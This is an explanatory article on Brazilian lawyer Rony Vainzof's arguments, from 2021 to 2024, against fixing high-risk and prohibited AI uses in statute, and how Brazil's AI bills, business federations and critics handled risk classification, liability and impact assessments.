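# Rony Vainzof's critique of risk classification and high-risk lists in Brazil's AI bills

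## Rony Vainzof and the risk categories in Brazil's AI bills

Rony Vainzof is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in digital law and has spoken for business federations on AI regulation since 2021. He argues that an AI law should set criteria for judging risk and leave each sector and its regulator to decide which uses are risky. He advises FecomercioSP, the federation of commerce, services and tourism businesses of São Paulo state, on data protection, and in May 2022 he signed its *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022) as a consultant. He was then also a partner in the law firm Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof and a director at FIESP, the federation of São Paulo's industries, where he headed the defence and security department. By May 2024 he was executive secretary of the Fórum Empresarial LGPD, a forum of business associations named after Brazil's data protection law.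 An undated directory entry, Best Lawyers' *Rony Vainzof*, lists his current firm as VLK Advogados.

These bodies represent companies. FecomercioSP says its purpose is to represent and defend the interests of the trades it covers, and it lists defence of the free market among its values. Vainzof's cover note to the 2022 text allowed its use only in defence of the federation's interests. The forum is broader, and Fórum Empresarial LGPD (2025) puts its membership at more than 100 associations. In May 2024 Vainzof wrote to the Senate in Fórum Empresarial LGPD's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), which 24 associations signed. They included FecomercioSP and associations of software companies, cloud providers, payment firms, startups, private universities and shopping centres, but no consumer body or trade union. Texts of this kind state the position of a client or a membership, which the signatory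 may or may not share.

The dispute is about one part of risk-based regulation, which imposes heavier legal duties on uses of technology that could do more harm. A program that recommends songs carries few duties, and one that helps a doctor read a scan carries many, even if the two run on similar software. Most of the heavier duties are ex ante rules, which apply before anyone uses the system or is harmed by it, so a company needs to know early which class its system belongs to. The lawyer Patricia Peck, in *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, told senators that everything starts with this classification, because it determines whether a use is viable at all and how many requirements apply to it.

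### The bills

Brazil's Congress has had bills for a general AI law before it since 2019. The ones that matter for Vainzof's argument run as follows.

- 29 September 2021: the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed Bill 21/2020, a short text made up mostly of principles. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for a coalition of digital-rights groups, objected that it did not even provide for an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of a system's effects on people's rights.
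- 17 February 2022: Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for Bill 21/2020 and two Senate bills. As Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, recounts, the commission heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written submissions and delivered its draft on 6 December 2022.
- May 2023: Pacheco filed a bill built on that draft, Bill 2338/2023.
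- 2024: a temporary Senate committee, the CTIA, rewrote the bill. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, put out several drafts. The forum's letter dates one to 24 April, the lawyers' institute IAB dates another to 4 July, and the news outlet Brasil de Fato reported a further version on 28 November.
- 10 December 2024: the full Senate passed the bill, five days after the CTIA had voted on it. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), has it going to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.
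- 20 May 2025: a special committee of the Chamber began its work, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and Luísa Canziani in the chair, according to Congresso em Foco (2025). Canziani had been rapporteur of Bill 21/2020. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings up to 30 September, and in July 2026 Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after that year's elections.

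### How the bill of May 2023 sorts a system

Bill 21/2020 did not have the kind of risk classes that Vainzof later contested, but Bill 2338/2023 did. Its drafters modelled it on the EU AI Act, and a law-firm memo, Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), described it as largely inspired by European legislation. Article numbers changed as senators rewrote the text. Article 13 covers the preliminary assessment in the bill as filed, but prohibited uses in the version that the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) analysed after the Senate vote.

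The bill uses "supplier" for anyone that develops or commissions an AI system to market it or to offer a service with it under its own name. Under Article 13, the supplier must carry out a preliminary assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must assign the system a degree of risk. For a general-purpose system, the assessment must include the uses the supplier indicates. A supplier that concludes its system is not high risk must keep a record of the assessment so that it can later be held to account.

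The company therefore classifies its own system first. A "competent authority", a federal body that the executive would designate, may reclassify the system after giving notice, and may order an algorithmic impact assessment to inform its inquiry. If the system is found to be high risk, the full set of duties applies, and the supplier may also face penalties if its assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

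At the top of the scale stands excessive risk, the category of prohibited uses. Article 14 contains three:

- subliminal techniques that aim to make people act in ways harmful to their health or safety, or have that effect;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group, such as children or disabled people, to the same end;
- scoring of citizens by public authorities, on their social behaviour or personality, to decide access to goods, services and public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

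Article 15 also almost bans police from using continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition. Police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it, and only in three situations: prosecuting crimes that carry a maximum sentence of more than two years, searching for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress.

Article 17 lists fourteen purposes that make an AI system high risk. Companies may offer and use high-risk systems but have extra duties. Five of the purposes concern a person's access to work, schooling, money or help: education and training, recruitment and the management of workers, eligibility for essential services, credit scoring, and the dispatch of emergency services. Another five concern courts, police and other state powers: the administration of justice, criminal investigation and public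 security, the analysis of large data sets on crime, investigations by administrative authorities, and migration and border control. The remaining four are autonomous vehicles, health applications, biometric identification, and safety devices in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity networks.

These entries vary widely in breadth. Autonomous vehicles count as high-risk only when their use can endanger people's physical integrity. The health entry has no such condition and covers applications in the area of health, "including" those that assist diagnosis. Read literally, it puts a clinic's appointment-booking assistant in the same class as a program that looks for tumours. Article 17 also provides no way for a supplier to show that a particular system within a listed purpose is harmless.

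Most of the retail uses of AI that FecomercioSP described to the Senate in 2022, such as restocking, pricing, delivery routes and customer-service chatbots, fall outside Article 17's high-risk list. The list does include software that screens job applicants or rates customers' credit. The high-risk rules would therefore apply to a member such as a supermarket chain mainly as an employer, and also as a lender if it grants store credit.

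The duties rise with the class, and so does a company's exposure in court.

| Class | What puts a system there | Main consequences | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Article 14 | Ban; at least a fine, and for companies a suspension of activities | Strict |
| High risk | The fourteen purposes in Article 17, or reclassification by the authority | General duties, plus those of Articles 20 to 26 | Strict |
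| Everything else | Neither of the above | General duties, and a record of the preliminary assessment | Presumed fault |

The general duties in Article 19 bind both suppliers and operators. An operator is anyone who uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Suppliers and operators must tell people when they are dealing with AI, manage data to reduce discriminatory bias, and build in information security from the start. Anyone affected by a system may also ask for an explanation of its decision, which is normally due within fifteen days. These duties and the right to an explanation apply whatever the system's risk class, which is one reason a business body might care about the bill even if its members' systems are not on the high-risk list.

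High-risk systems must also have technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, measures to make results explainable, and human supervisors who can override or stop the system. Public bodies must hold a consultation and a hearing before using a high-risk system.

The largest addition is the algorithmic impact assessment. A functionally independent team with the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge must carry out preparation, understanding of the risk, mitigation and monitoring. It must record the system's benefits and its known and foreseeable risks, including how likely the harms are, how many people they could affect and how serious they would be. The authority receives the result, the conclusions become public subject to trade secrets, and the team must keep the assessment up to date for as long as the system is in use. The assessment therefore covers likelihood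 and severity for each system, but by then the list has usually determined the system's class, and a finding of low risk would not change it.

Article 27 ties civil liability to the risk class. A supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system is strictly liable, which means it owes compensation for its share in the harm even if it did nothing wrong. For all other systems, the court presumes the supplier or operator was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Each breach of the bill's rules can also bring an administrative fine of up to R$50 million, capped for private companies at 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil.

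Under Article 18, the same authority may add new cases to the prohibited and high-risk lists if they meet at least one of nine criteria. Some are demanding, such as harm that is irreversible or hard to reverse, or a record of damage by a similar system. Others are broad, such as whether a system could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service. The remaining criteria cover the scale of use, the potential for material, moral or discriminatory harm, effects on vulnerable groups, opacity, how easily the data identify people, and people's reasonable expectations about their data, especially confidentiality.

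Before adding an entry to the list, the authority must consult the public and the sectoral regulator, if the field has one, and analyse the regulatory impact. A sectoral regulator is an existing agency for one field, such as the central bank for finance. It cannot veto an addition. Article 18 mentions only additions, so removing an entry would presumably require a new law.

### A list in the statute, or criteria for each case

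A statutory list classifies a whole field of uses in advance. If legislators decide that credit scoring is dangerous enough to require extra duties, those duties apply to every system that scores people's credit, whether it is used for mortgages or for washing machines bought in instalments. Under a law based on criteria, someone assesses each system against factors set out in the law: how many people it affects, what they could lose, and whether staff can correct a mistake. The system used for mortgages might then be put in a different risk class from the one used for washing machines.

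The list is easier for outsiders to check. A job applicant rejected by a program can read Article 17 and know that someone had to do an impact assessment. Under criteria, she would have to contest the company's own estimate of how likely and how serious the harm was, usually without seeing the system. Criteria work better for the clinic's booking assistant because they can separate trivial from dangerous uses within one field, but the result depends on who applies them. A company that classifies its own product has a reason to rate the risk low, and a regulator needs staff and time to classify every product.

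Business-side critics in the Senate also stressed context. Peck doubted that a law could sensibly list banned types of system when so much depends on how and where a system is used. She also warned that later reclassification would unsettle long-term investment, which is a drawback of flexible methods too. A similar objection to a later draft's list of high-risk areas appears in an amendment on file at the Senate, along with a request to consider the probability and severity of harm in each application.

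The drafters would have denied ignoring context, since Pacheco wrote in his justification for the bill that how heavily the technology is regulated depends on the potential risks of the context in which people apply it. He used "context" to mean something like a field of use, such as hiring or credit. FecomercioSP wanted a more specific assessment in its 2022 submission, with each application judged case by case and by sector.

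Both sides also agreed that there should be a high-risk class. Vainzof signed a submission that accepted compulsory governance measures for high-risk systems and proposed that sectoral self-regulatory bodies could use codes of conduct to define which activities are high-risk. Article 30 of Pacheco's bill also provides for industry codes, which the authority may approve. However, adopting a code counts only as a sign of good faith, which the authority considers when it sets a penalty, and the article gives the codes no role in deciding what is high-risk.

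## 2021 to 2023: the case against fixing risk categories in law

Vainzof argued against risk lists well before Pacheco's bill proposed one for Brazil. On 30 August 2021 he spoke at a Chamber of Deputies hearing on Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber passed a month later. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act that April, with prohibited practices and a list of high-risk uses. Vainzof's advice to the deputies was roughly to adopt the duties in that proposal and leave out the lists.

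### The slides of August 2021

Vainzof (2021), in *Princípios, direitos e deveres para o uso de IA (PL 21/2020)*, began with two European cases. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against an algorithm the Dutch government used to detect social security fraud, because its rules were not clear enough for anyone to verify. In June 2021 the Italian authorities fined a food-delivery company €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to contest decisions that cut them off from work. He also pointed to some 80 published documents on AI ethics, which agreed on principles such as transparency, but only in the abstract.

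He then told the deputies that a law made of principles brings legal uncertainty, while a law made of procedures may be too rigid. The slide has a question mark after "rigidity" but not after "legal uncertainty", so he seems to have been surer of the problem with principles alone.

His way out was to regulate procedure without naming the uses. The law should contain no absolute prohibitions. It should not define high risk in advance either, but leave that to later legislation, regulation or self-regulation in each sector, as the technology matured in Brazil and people could identify its risks more precisely. It should, however, set minimum governance standards, compulsory for uses of elevated risk and voluntary for the rest. There were eight compulsory duties:

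- an impact analysis that covers expected uses and possible misuse;
- control of training, test and validation data, including checks for discriminatory bias;
- documentation of how the system works and of the decisions behind its design;
- automatic logs of its operation;
- human-machine interfaces that someone can audit effectively;
- openness about the use of AI in dealings with people;
- transparency in how the system reaches decisions and how to interpret its results;
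- tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Most of Vainzof's eight duties reappear in Bill 2338/2023, which adds a requirement for human supervisors who can stop a high-risk system. He therefore accepted ex ante duties for dangerous systems, but he objected to specifying those systems in advance in a general AI law.

Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues turned the scheme into draft articles in the undated *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20*. Under the draft, a system has elevated risk if a law or a regulator's act designates it as such because its normal use or foreseeable misuse endangers civil liberties and fundamental rights. The company must have technical documentation ready before marketing the system. Companies with less risky systems must still take security measures suited to the risks, and may show that they have done so by joining a code of conduct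 or earning a seal.

The words "designated by law" also appear in the slides. In 2021 Vainzof wanted the general AI statute to leave out risk categories, but a later law could still have classified some medical software, for example, as high-risk.

The rest of the draft set up regulated self-regulation. Companies or their associations would write codes of conduct, which a public authority could recognise, and an outside body accredited by that authority could supervise compliance. The science ministry would also recognise a self-regulatory institution formed by AI companies if it met two conditions. The institution would have to run a complaints platform with independent analysts, drawn from consumer bodies, the press and universities among others, and report to the ministry every six months. The draft articles contain no fines.

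The Câmara dos Deputados adopted the flexibility Vainzof wanted but not the eight duties that were supposed to make it safe. Its final text, dated 30 September 2021, has no bans and no high-risk list. Article 6 requires public bodies to act sector by sector and in proportion to each system's concrete risk, weighed against its benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI. Under Article 8, sectoral bodies monitor risk in each concrete case and recognise self-regulatory institutions. If an agency finds that a particular system is high-risk, the bill only lets it ask the company about its safety measures.

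### The submission and the hearing of May 2022

When the Senate's jurists asked for contributions, Vainzof made much the same case for a client, FecomercioSP. In the text he signed on 4 May 2022, he argued that sectors differ in their data, their aims and the values at stake, so each needs its own priorities and risk estimate. He kept seven of the eight duties as compulsory measures for high-risk systems, dropping the auditable interface, and added a requirement that the impact analysis include measures to reduce the risks. For everything else he relied on good market practice, with quality seals as an incentive.

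The submission advises against bans on specific applications and against "command and control" regulation, on the grounds that people might not accept such rules and that the economy would lose future benefits. It states more firmly that a law consisting only of principles does not secure adequate risk assessments.

The largest difference concerns who decides what is high-risk. Vainzof's 2021 slides were inconsistent on this point. On one slide he left the definition to sectoral self-regulation, and on the next he left the designation to a law or a regulator. Under the 2022 proposal, sectoral codes would decide what is high-risk, with public recognition to follow, so an industry would help decide which of its own products carried the compulsory duties.

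Vainzof also defended fault-based liability in the submission. He wrote that strict liability would discourage investment, and that companies might pass the cost on to consumers without making anyone safer. Liability later became part of the dispute over lists because Pacheco's bill imposes strict liability for systems labeled high-risk.

Nine days later Vainzof spoke for the federation at the jurists' hearing. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he compared a customer-service chatbot with facial recognition, credit scores, robot-assisted surgery and driverless cars, and concluded that the level of risk should depend on the sector and the case. He then gave examples of harm. COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, used data such as address and arrests that could disadvantage black people. A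 recruitment program had learned from a decade of mostly male CVs to mark women down. A bank in Hungary had analysed the emotion in customers' voices to decide whom to call back first.

Criminal risk assessment and recruitment are both among the fourteen purposes in Article 17 of the later bill, so its list would have covered them. The Hungarian bank's system probably falls outside all fourteen, which supports Vainzof's view that legislators cannot foresee every harmful use. But it is also an awkward example for him, because a retail code might well have classed a routine service task like sorting customer calls as low risk.

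Vainzof wanted existing bodies to handle enforcement, including the ANPD, the central bank, the health regulator Anvisa and the federal medical council. A council attached to the science ministry, with members from regulators, business, universities and civil society, would help them apply the law consistently. Private monitoring bodies could supervise the codes, as in European data protection, while the public authorities checked whether the codes and monitors were working.

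Paloma Mendes, who spoke next for an association concerned with the public governance of personal data, also favoured responsive regulation, in which a regulator tries persuasion first and moves to penalties if a company keeps breaking the rules. But she argued that self-regulation alone was not enough for AI, and she wanted an independent regulator to work alongside the existing agencies.

### FecomercioSP's ten points of August 2023

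By August 2023, Pacheco's list had been before the Senate for three months. FecomercioSP's *Marco regulatório da IA no Brasil* does not name the bill, but its fifth point addresses a central part of it. The federation's council for digital economy and innovation produced the document with Vainzof's technical support, so it is the federation's statement rather than one made in his own name.

In point 5, the federation argued that the statute should set general criteria for assessing risk rather than fix the risk levels itself. Classification should come later, in context, and weigh the potential harm against the safeguards available at that moment. The sector that uses the AI should assess the risk as the technology matures and people better understand the risks of each activity. This last recommendation repeats Vainzof's 2021 slide almost word for word, but the emphasis on safeguards is new.

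The federation's ten points also replaced the eight duties of 2021 and the seven of 2022 with "minimum parameters" of governance, which they did not list. The federation dropped the objection to outright bans but did not endorse any. Vainzof had warned against bare principles in both earlier texts, but the federation now asked for a principle-based law modeled on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. It still supported regulated self-regulation, so the reversal was only partial, but companies would learn much less about their duties from the ten points than from the 2021 slides.

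The federation also opposed a new AI agency, new civil liability rules and new administrative penalties, because it thought existing law already covered these matters. Some of these positions may reflect the federation's views more than those of Vainzof, its consultant. The timing probably explains some of them too, since a business federation facing a long list of duties has little reason to propose more.

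### The argument step by step

Taken together, the three documents contain an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, comparable to the steam engine, electricity or the internet.
2. Its risk depends on what someone uses it for and in what setting.
3. The risk also depends on the available safeguards, and these improve.
4. A list in a statute records legislators' judgement at one moment, and only another slow legislative process can revise it.
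5. A fixed list will therefore go out of date and put some uses in the wrong class, so the statute should contain criteria and leave the classification to people closer to the use.

The fourth step is mostly implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. The lawyer Pedro Ramos stated it explicitly that August in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, warning that innovation could quickly make high-risk lists in the body of the law outdated. He also objected to vagueness, and thought Bill 21/2020 was too broad.

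The first two premises are true, but they are weaker objections to Pacheco's bill than they appear. Article 17 lists purposes, so it already regulates the use and not the technology, as the federation asks in its first point. Vainzof can show that the list is too crude only if risk varies widely within a single listed purpose. Most of his comparisons in 2022 were between purposes, which a list can treat differently.

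Later research provided some evidence of differences between AI systems that serve the same purpose. *100 IA*, a 2024 study by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, compared 110 Brazilian uses of AI with the Senate draft of June 2024 and judged 38 of them, or 35%, potentially high-risk. A similar European exercise had found 18%. Health accounted for 17 of the 38. In that field, the study found that the same phrase about assisting diagnosis and medical procedures could cover both a program that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients and one that helps doctors keep up with the literature.

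This is a good example of how Pacheco's original health entry was too broad. It is a weaker objection to the draft that ITS Rio tested, which applied only where there was a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. A reading aid would probably not qualify. Lawmakers can fix some bad entries by redrafting them, without abolishing the list. The 35% figure is also weak evidence about Brazil as a whole, because the sample was not representative and 42% of it came from health.

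The point about safeguards is stronger in one respect, because the authority in Pacheco's bill can only add entries to the high-risk list, so a use that became much safer would stay there until Congress acted. But if good safeguards can take a system out of the high-risk class, someone has to establish that they work, which is one purpose of an impact assessment. Otherwise, a company could avoid the assessment by citing safeguards that no one had tested.

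The federation's example of how lists go out of date was generative AI, which arrived while the world was still debating regulation. This suggests that a list will miss new dangers at least as often as it exaggerates old ones. Waiting for the technology to mature has the same weakness. At the 2022 hearing, the law professor Caitlin Mulholland also wanted to judge risk by the probability and severity of harm, but she would treat an unknown risk as high, or even prohibit the use, until people knew more. In the Senate's minutes, Vainzof's approach to unknown risks leaves room for experiment, while Mulholland's puts the burden on the company that wants to go ahead.

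### Stock control, credit scoring and medical AI

The 2022 submission gives three examples of AI use that help compare the two approaches. Shops use AI to decide when to reorder goods and how much to buy. Lenders use it to score customers' credit, and Vainzof thought that being able to explain those decisions mattered more than accuracy. In medicine he put accuracy first, because a mistake can injure a patient. The table compares Pacheco's bill with the scheme Vainzof described in the submission and at the hearing. He did not assign each use to a particular regulator, but of the agencies he named, the central bank is the likely one for credit and the health bodies for medicine.

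| Use | Under the list: who classifies, and when | Under the list: duties | Under his scheme: who classifies, and when | Under his scheme: duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop stock control | The supplier, before the system goes on the market; no listed purpose applies | General duties and a record of the assessment | The retail sector, through a code, if it ever sees a need | Good market practice, perhaps a seal |
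| Credit scoring | Congress, in the statute; the supplier applies the label before launch | All high-risk duties, including an impact assessment | A lenders' code or the central bank, after studying the use | If high-risk, the seven measures, with most weight on explanation |
| Medical AI | Congress, for health applications generally; the supplier applies the label before launch | All high-risk duties, including an impact assessment | A sector code, Anvisa or the medical council, application by application | If high-risk, the seven measures, with most weight on accuracy |

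The choice between a high-risk list and Vainzof's scheme makes little difference for stock control, apart from some paperwork and the general duties. It matters more for credit scoring. Under the list, a lender knows from the day the law takes effect that it must carry out an impact assessment, whereas under Vainzof's scheme compulsory measures would apply only once a code or a regulator required them. Until then, customers would have to rely on the data protection law, the consumer code and the law on credit histories, which the federation cited in 2023 as existing protection. The submission also leaves open whether a shop that scores customers for its own instalment plans belongs to retail or to finance.

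Medical AI is Vainzof's strongest example. A regulator that already knows medical products could distinguish the radiation program from the reading aid, and could require greater accuracy from the first without imposing excessive paperwork on the second. Pacheco's bill accounts for some of these differences in Article 20, which requires companies to test a high-risk system to a level suited to its sector and type of application. But this flexibility applies only after a system has been classified as high-risk, and it cannot remove that classification.

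### Who checks the company's own classification

Pacheco's bill lets a public authority correct the supplier's own risk classification. In the federation's scheme, the sector assesses the risk. As a check, point 5 lets regulators inspect, punish and hold liable whoever develops or applies the AI if that party assesses the risk wrongly and fails in its duty of care.

At the hearing, Vainzof had argued for trusting this arrangement because companies know their systems better than the state does and persuasion usually costs less than surveillance and distrust. He added that clear minimum standards would help a judge decide whether a company had been careful enough. These are fair arguments, but the ten points omit the accredited monitors proposed in 2021, which would have added an outside check.

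The details of the sanction cause problems. Point 5 requires both a wrong assessment and a lack of care, so a company that underestimated the risk after a careful study might escape the sanction. Point 4 rejects a new system of penalties and relies on those in existing laws. The ANPD can already punish unlawful use of personal data, and consumer bodies can act when a customer suffers harm, but it is much harder to see which existing penalty would apply to a lender that had put its scoring program in too low a class before anything went wrong.

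Such a mistake is also harder to prove under criteria than under a list. Detailed sector codes could make it easier to prove, but the industry would write the first version.

Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft summary of the submissions to the jurists, reports a related complaint from civil society and universities that Bill 21/2020 had no effective means of enforcement and no clear penalties. It lists FecomercioSP among the business bodies that praised the principle-based approach. FecomercioSP's submission did praise it, but the summary omits Vainzof's warning, in the same submission, that principles were not enough.

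Staffing is another problem. The federation wanted the ANPD and other existing bodies to supervise AI, but its ten points include no extra money or staff for them. Yet it complained in 2023 that the ANPD still lacked the resources for its existing work, and gave this as a reason not to create another agency.

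## 2024: his response to the Senate's rewritten bill

Eight months after FecomercioSP published its ten points, the CTIA released a draft that came closer to them on who decides what is high-risk. Pacheco's bill had named fourteen high-risk purposes, but Article 15 of the draft of 24 April 2024 left the SIA, the proposed system of AI regulators, to regulate high-risk systems using criteria in the law. Idec (2024), a consumer association, quoted the article in its comments to the rapporteur and complained that the senators were putting off the rules on risk classes without even naming the authority responsible for them.

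Other parts of the bill had become more demanding, and the text had grown from about 40 articles to 70. Companies would still have to carry out preliminary and algorithmic impact assessments. Article 32 kept strict liability for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, and presumed fault for the rest. The bans now covered autonomous weapons, but only those that escape meaningful human control, have unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or would break international humanitarian law. Idec found the exceptions for live biometric identification in public places so wide that they almost became the rule.

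### The letter of 3 May

Nine days later, Vainzof signed the 24 associations' reply on behalf of Fórum Empresarial LGPD. The associations said the senators had made considerable progress. They welcomed the more dynamic parameters for high-risk systems, which sectoral regulators and good business practice would help define. They also welcomed seals and certificates, self-regulation, and sandboxes, where companies can test new systems for a limited time under special rules. Vainzof had wanted flexible high-risk criteria since 2021, so the associations objected mostly to the duties around the risk classes.

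One of these was the preliminary assessment, which they considered part of an excessive governance burden. Because it comes before the system reaches the market, a developer that sells one text-sorting tool to shops, banks and hospitals would have to grade its risk before knowing who will buy it or why. The objection is weaker for the buyers, who must also assess the system under the June 2024 wording but know what they want to use it for.

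The algorithmic impact assessment applies to systems whose use is already known, because the use is what makes a system high-risk. The associations objected that the statute prescribed the assessment in detail before any regulator had looked at the sector. They wanted regulators to choose the method according to the context and the safeguards available at the time. They also said the assessment overlapped with the impact reports in data protection law and with the requirements of the central bank and Anvisa.

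According to the associations, the new rights would apply to every system with an AI layer, and almost every Brazilian company would soon have several such layers in its management software. They predicted mass litigation in which judges would evaluate AI systems instead of the regulators who understood them. That same week, Idec asked senators to guarantee transparency and explanations for all systems, whatever their risk, which suggests that the April draft did not go as far as the associations feared.

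Courts decide liability after the harm, when the context is known. Under Article 32, however, the risk class would determine in advance whether a company could defend itself by proving it had taken care. The associations repeated Vainzof's 2022 warning about lost investment and higher costs. They preferred the existing codes, which already impose strict liability in some situations, together with regulated self-regulation that specified what a careful company does.

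They also opposed new fines, which they thought would punish the same conduct twice, and a central authority that outranked the other regulators. They asked for a collegiate SIA and, above all, more time. The committee hoped to vote that month.

### The speech of 11 June

The rapporteur's report, *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), released on 7 June with a full new text of the bill, met some of these demands. It dropped the special liability rules and left harm caused by AI to the Civil Code and the consumer code. A central authority would still coordinate the SIA, but it would have no hierarchical power over the sectoral regulators, who could simplify or waive the preliminary assessment. However, Article 14 of the new text named high-risk uses in the statute itself.

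The Senate debated this text four days later. Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024) records Vainzof speaking as a consultant to FecomercioSP. He welcomed the change on liability, which the federation had asked for, and the larger role for sectoral regulators. He then asked what existing law failed to protect. He argued that data protection law already dealt with discriminatory bias, and that the consumer code and Civil Code already dealt with opaque or faulty systems. He made exceptions for copyright, which he said needed updating, and for illicit deepfakes, which he wanted to regulate by context, as the electoral court had just done for elections.

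His most specific complaint concerned Article 5, which gave people a right to human involvement in the decisions of AI systems. Vainzof told the senators that this right applied to every system regardless of risk, which he said broke the logic of a risk-based law and would make most AI almost impracticable in Brazil. The opening line of Article 5 did grant its rights regardless of risk. But the clause on human involvement also required considering the context, the system's level of risk and the state of the technology, which Vainzof left out. A court could have read the clause as requiring almost no human involvement in a spam filter. He still had a point about litigation, since a judge might have had to decide how much involvement each system needed.

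He also asked the senators to delete the preliminary assessment and the duty to keep records of it for five years. He said the European Union had no such requirement for every AI system. This request is hard to reconcile with his 2022 argument that people should judge risk case by case, because the preliminary assessment is the point at which a company has to do that. Without it, a company would still need to work out its risk class to know its duties, but it would have no record to show if a regulator disagreed. He did not mention that sectoral regulators could waive the assessment, a power close to what he had been asking for.

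He questioned whether a law needed to list the skills of the people who carry out impact assessments, and repeated the warning about double punishment through fines. He preferred the United Kingdom's model, in which existing regulators were applying five common principles in their own fields.

He cited a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU AI Act would cost €31 billion and could cut investment in AI by almost 20%, but did not name the study. The estimate predates the Act's final text, and he did not explain how it would apply to Brazil. He had better support from Brazil's federal audit court, which had warned that this type of regulation could hold back innovation and make the country more dependent on imported technology.

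Vainzof did not criticise any entry on the high-risk list in this speech, or comment on any particular prohibited use. The associations had not discussed particular bans in May either. His silence on the bans is a little surprising, because he had opposed absolute bans in 2021 and at least two of the new ones involved his own examples or clients. The June text prohibited systems that use people's personality or past behaviour to estimate whether they will commit a crime or reoffend. This ban seems to cover COMPAS, the American program he had described to the jurists in 2022 as an example of harm.

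The other ban covered live biometric identification in places open to the public, with exceptions only for policing and the courts. Peck asked the senators how this ban would affect shopping centres, shops and bank branches that use such systems for security. The shopping-centre association had signed Vainzof's letter, and shops are a core part of FecomercioSP's membership.

### Who fills in a flexible law

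Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, defended the list in general terms before Vainzof spoke. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she argued that a very broad or principle-based law either has no effect or has to be filled in by judges, case by case and without settled standards. With a list, companies would know in advance which uses are high-risk. She said the list need not become rigid, because the SIA could update it after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis.

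The associations worried that new rights would send too many AI disputes to judges, while Frazão worried that vague law would. Her argument is weaker against Vainzof's earlier proposals, which left the detail to regulators and industry codes, than against his June speech, in which he relied mainly on the Civil Code, the consumer code and data protection law. Much of that law is general, and until regulators act, a judge usually has to decide what it requires of a recruitment program or a chatbot.

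Gomes accepted part of the case for flexibility. Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, had proposed removing the authority's power to update the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. Gomes rejected the amendment because new applications appeared too quickly for the legislative process. Vainzof objects to fixed lists for the same reason, but Gomes concluded that Congress should write a list and let regulators revise it. Senator Marcos Pontes gave an example of a use that might later need to be moved to a lower risk class. He said facial recognition made more mistakes with black people and could count as high-risk now, but the technology might improve.

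The best example of a badly drawn entry came from Geber Ramalho, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Pernambuco. He agreed that nobody should leave university entrance exams to AI. But the education entry also covered the assessment and monitoring of students, and a tutoring program has to assess a pupil constantly to choose the next exercise. The entry therefore put a program that suggests extra fractions practice in the same category as one that decides who gets into university. This variation within a single purpose supports Vainzof's argument. Once aware of the problem, senators could have addressed it by limiting the entry to decisions about admission or grades.

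Criteria can be as poorly drafted as lists. The digital-law attorney Ana Paula Bialer told the senators that the criteria for identifying further high-risk systems were too vague, especially the one on large-scale use. Almost all AI operates at scale, so that criterion could cover a pharmacy's stock control or a customer-service chatbot. Vainzof wanted to keep such routine uses out of the high-risk class, and this criterion was more likely than the list to put them there.

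Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil argued that some duties should apply to every system because the state cannot know all the risks AI will produce. Companies and others must therefore help find them, which requires transparency at every level of risk. On this view, records from supposedly harmless systems are useful because some of those systems will turn out to be in the wrong class. Vainzof's proposal to drop the preliminary assessment would have removed one such record. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist who also wanted more time for the bill, took a position between Zanatta's and Vainzof's. She thought sectoral regulators should define what a good preliminary assessment involves, but she also thought the duties for high-risk systems were still so complex and costly that they favoured large companies.

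### Credit scoring and the high-risk label

Credit scoring had been on Pacheco's list, but it is unclear whether the June text kept it there. In his report, Gomes accepted only part of another of Viana's amendments. He agreed to narrow the range of biometric systems classed as high-risk, but refused to remove the assessment of people's capacity to take on debt, writing that it undeniably had serious consequences for people. Yet Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the Finance Ministry's secretary for economic reforms, praised him in the debate for leaving credit analysis off the list. The lawyer Estela Aranha, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, also spoke as if it were absent. Gomes spoke again at the end and corrected neither of them, so the list probably omitted credit scoring, despite his report.

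Barbosa Pinto's case rested on differences between the Brazilian and European credit markets, which he set out in the Senado Federal debate:

- Consumers in Europe paid average interest of about 10% a year, and Brazilians about 10% a month. Refusing someone a loan in Europe almost denied a basic right, he said, but at Brazilian rates lenders should perhaps refuse more often.
- More than half of Brazil's economically active population had a negative credit score and still received loans, often on predatory terms.
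- A few banks dominated the market. New lenders lacked their historical data and could compete only by using algorithms.

Vainzof thought it was too early to put credit on the high-risk list, and noted that regulators could add it later. He also accepted that algorithms tend to discriminate by sex and race, and was open to a rule on this.

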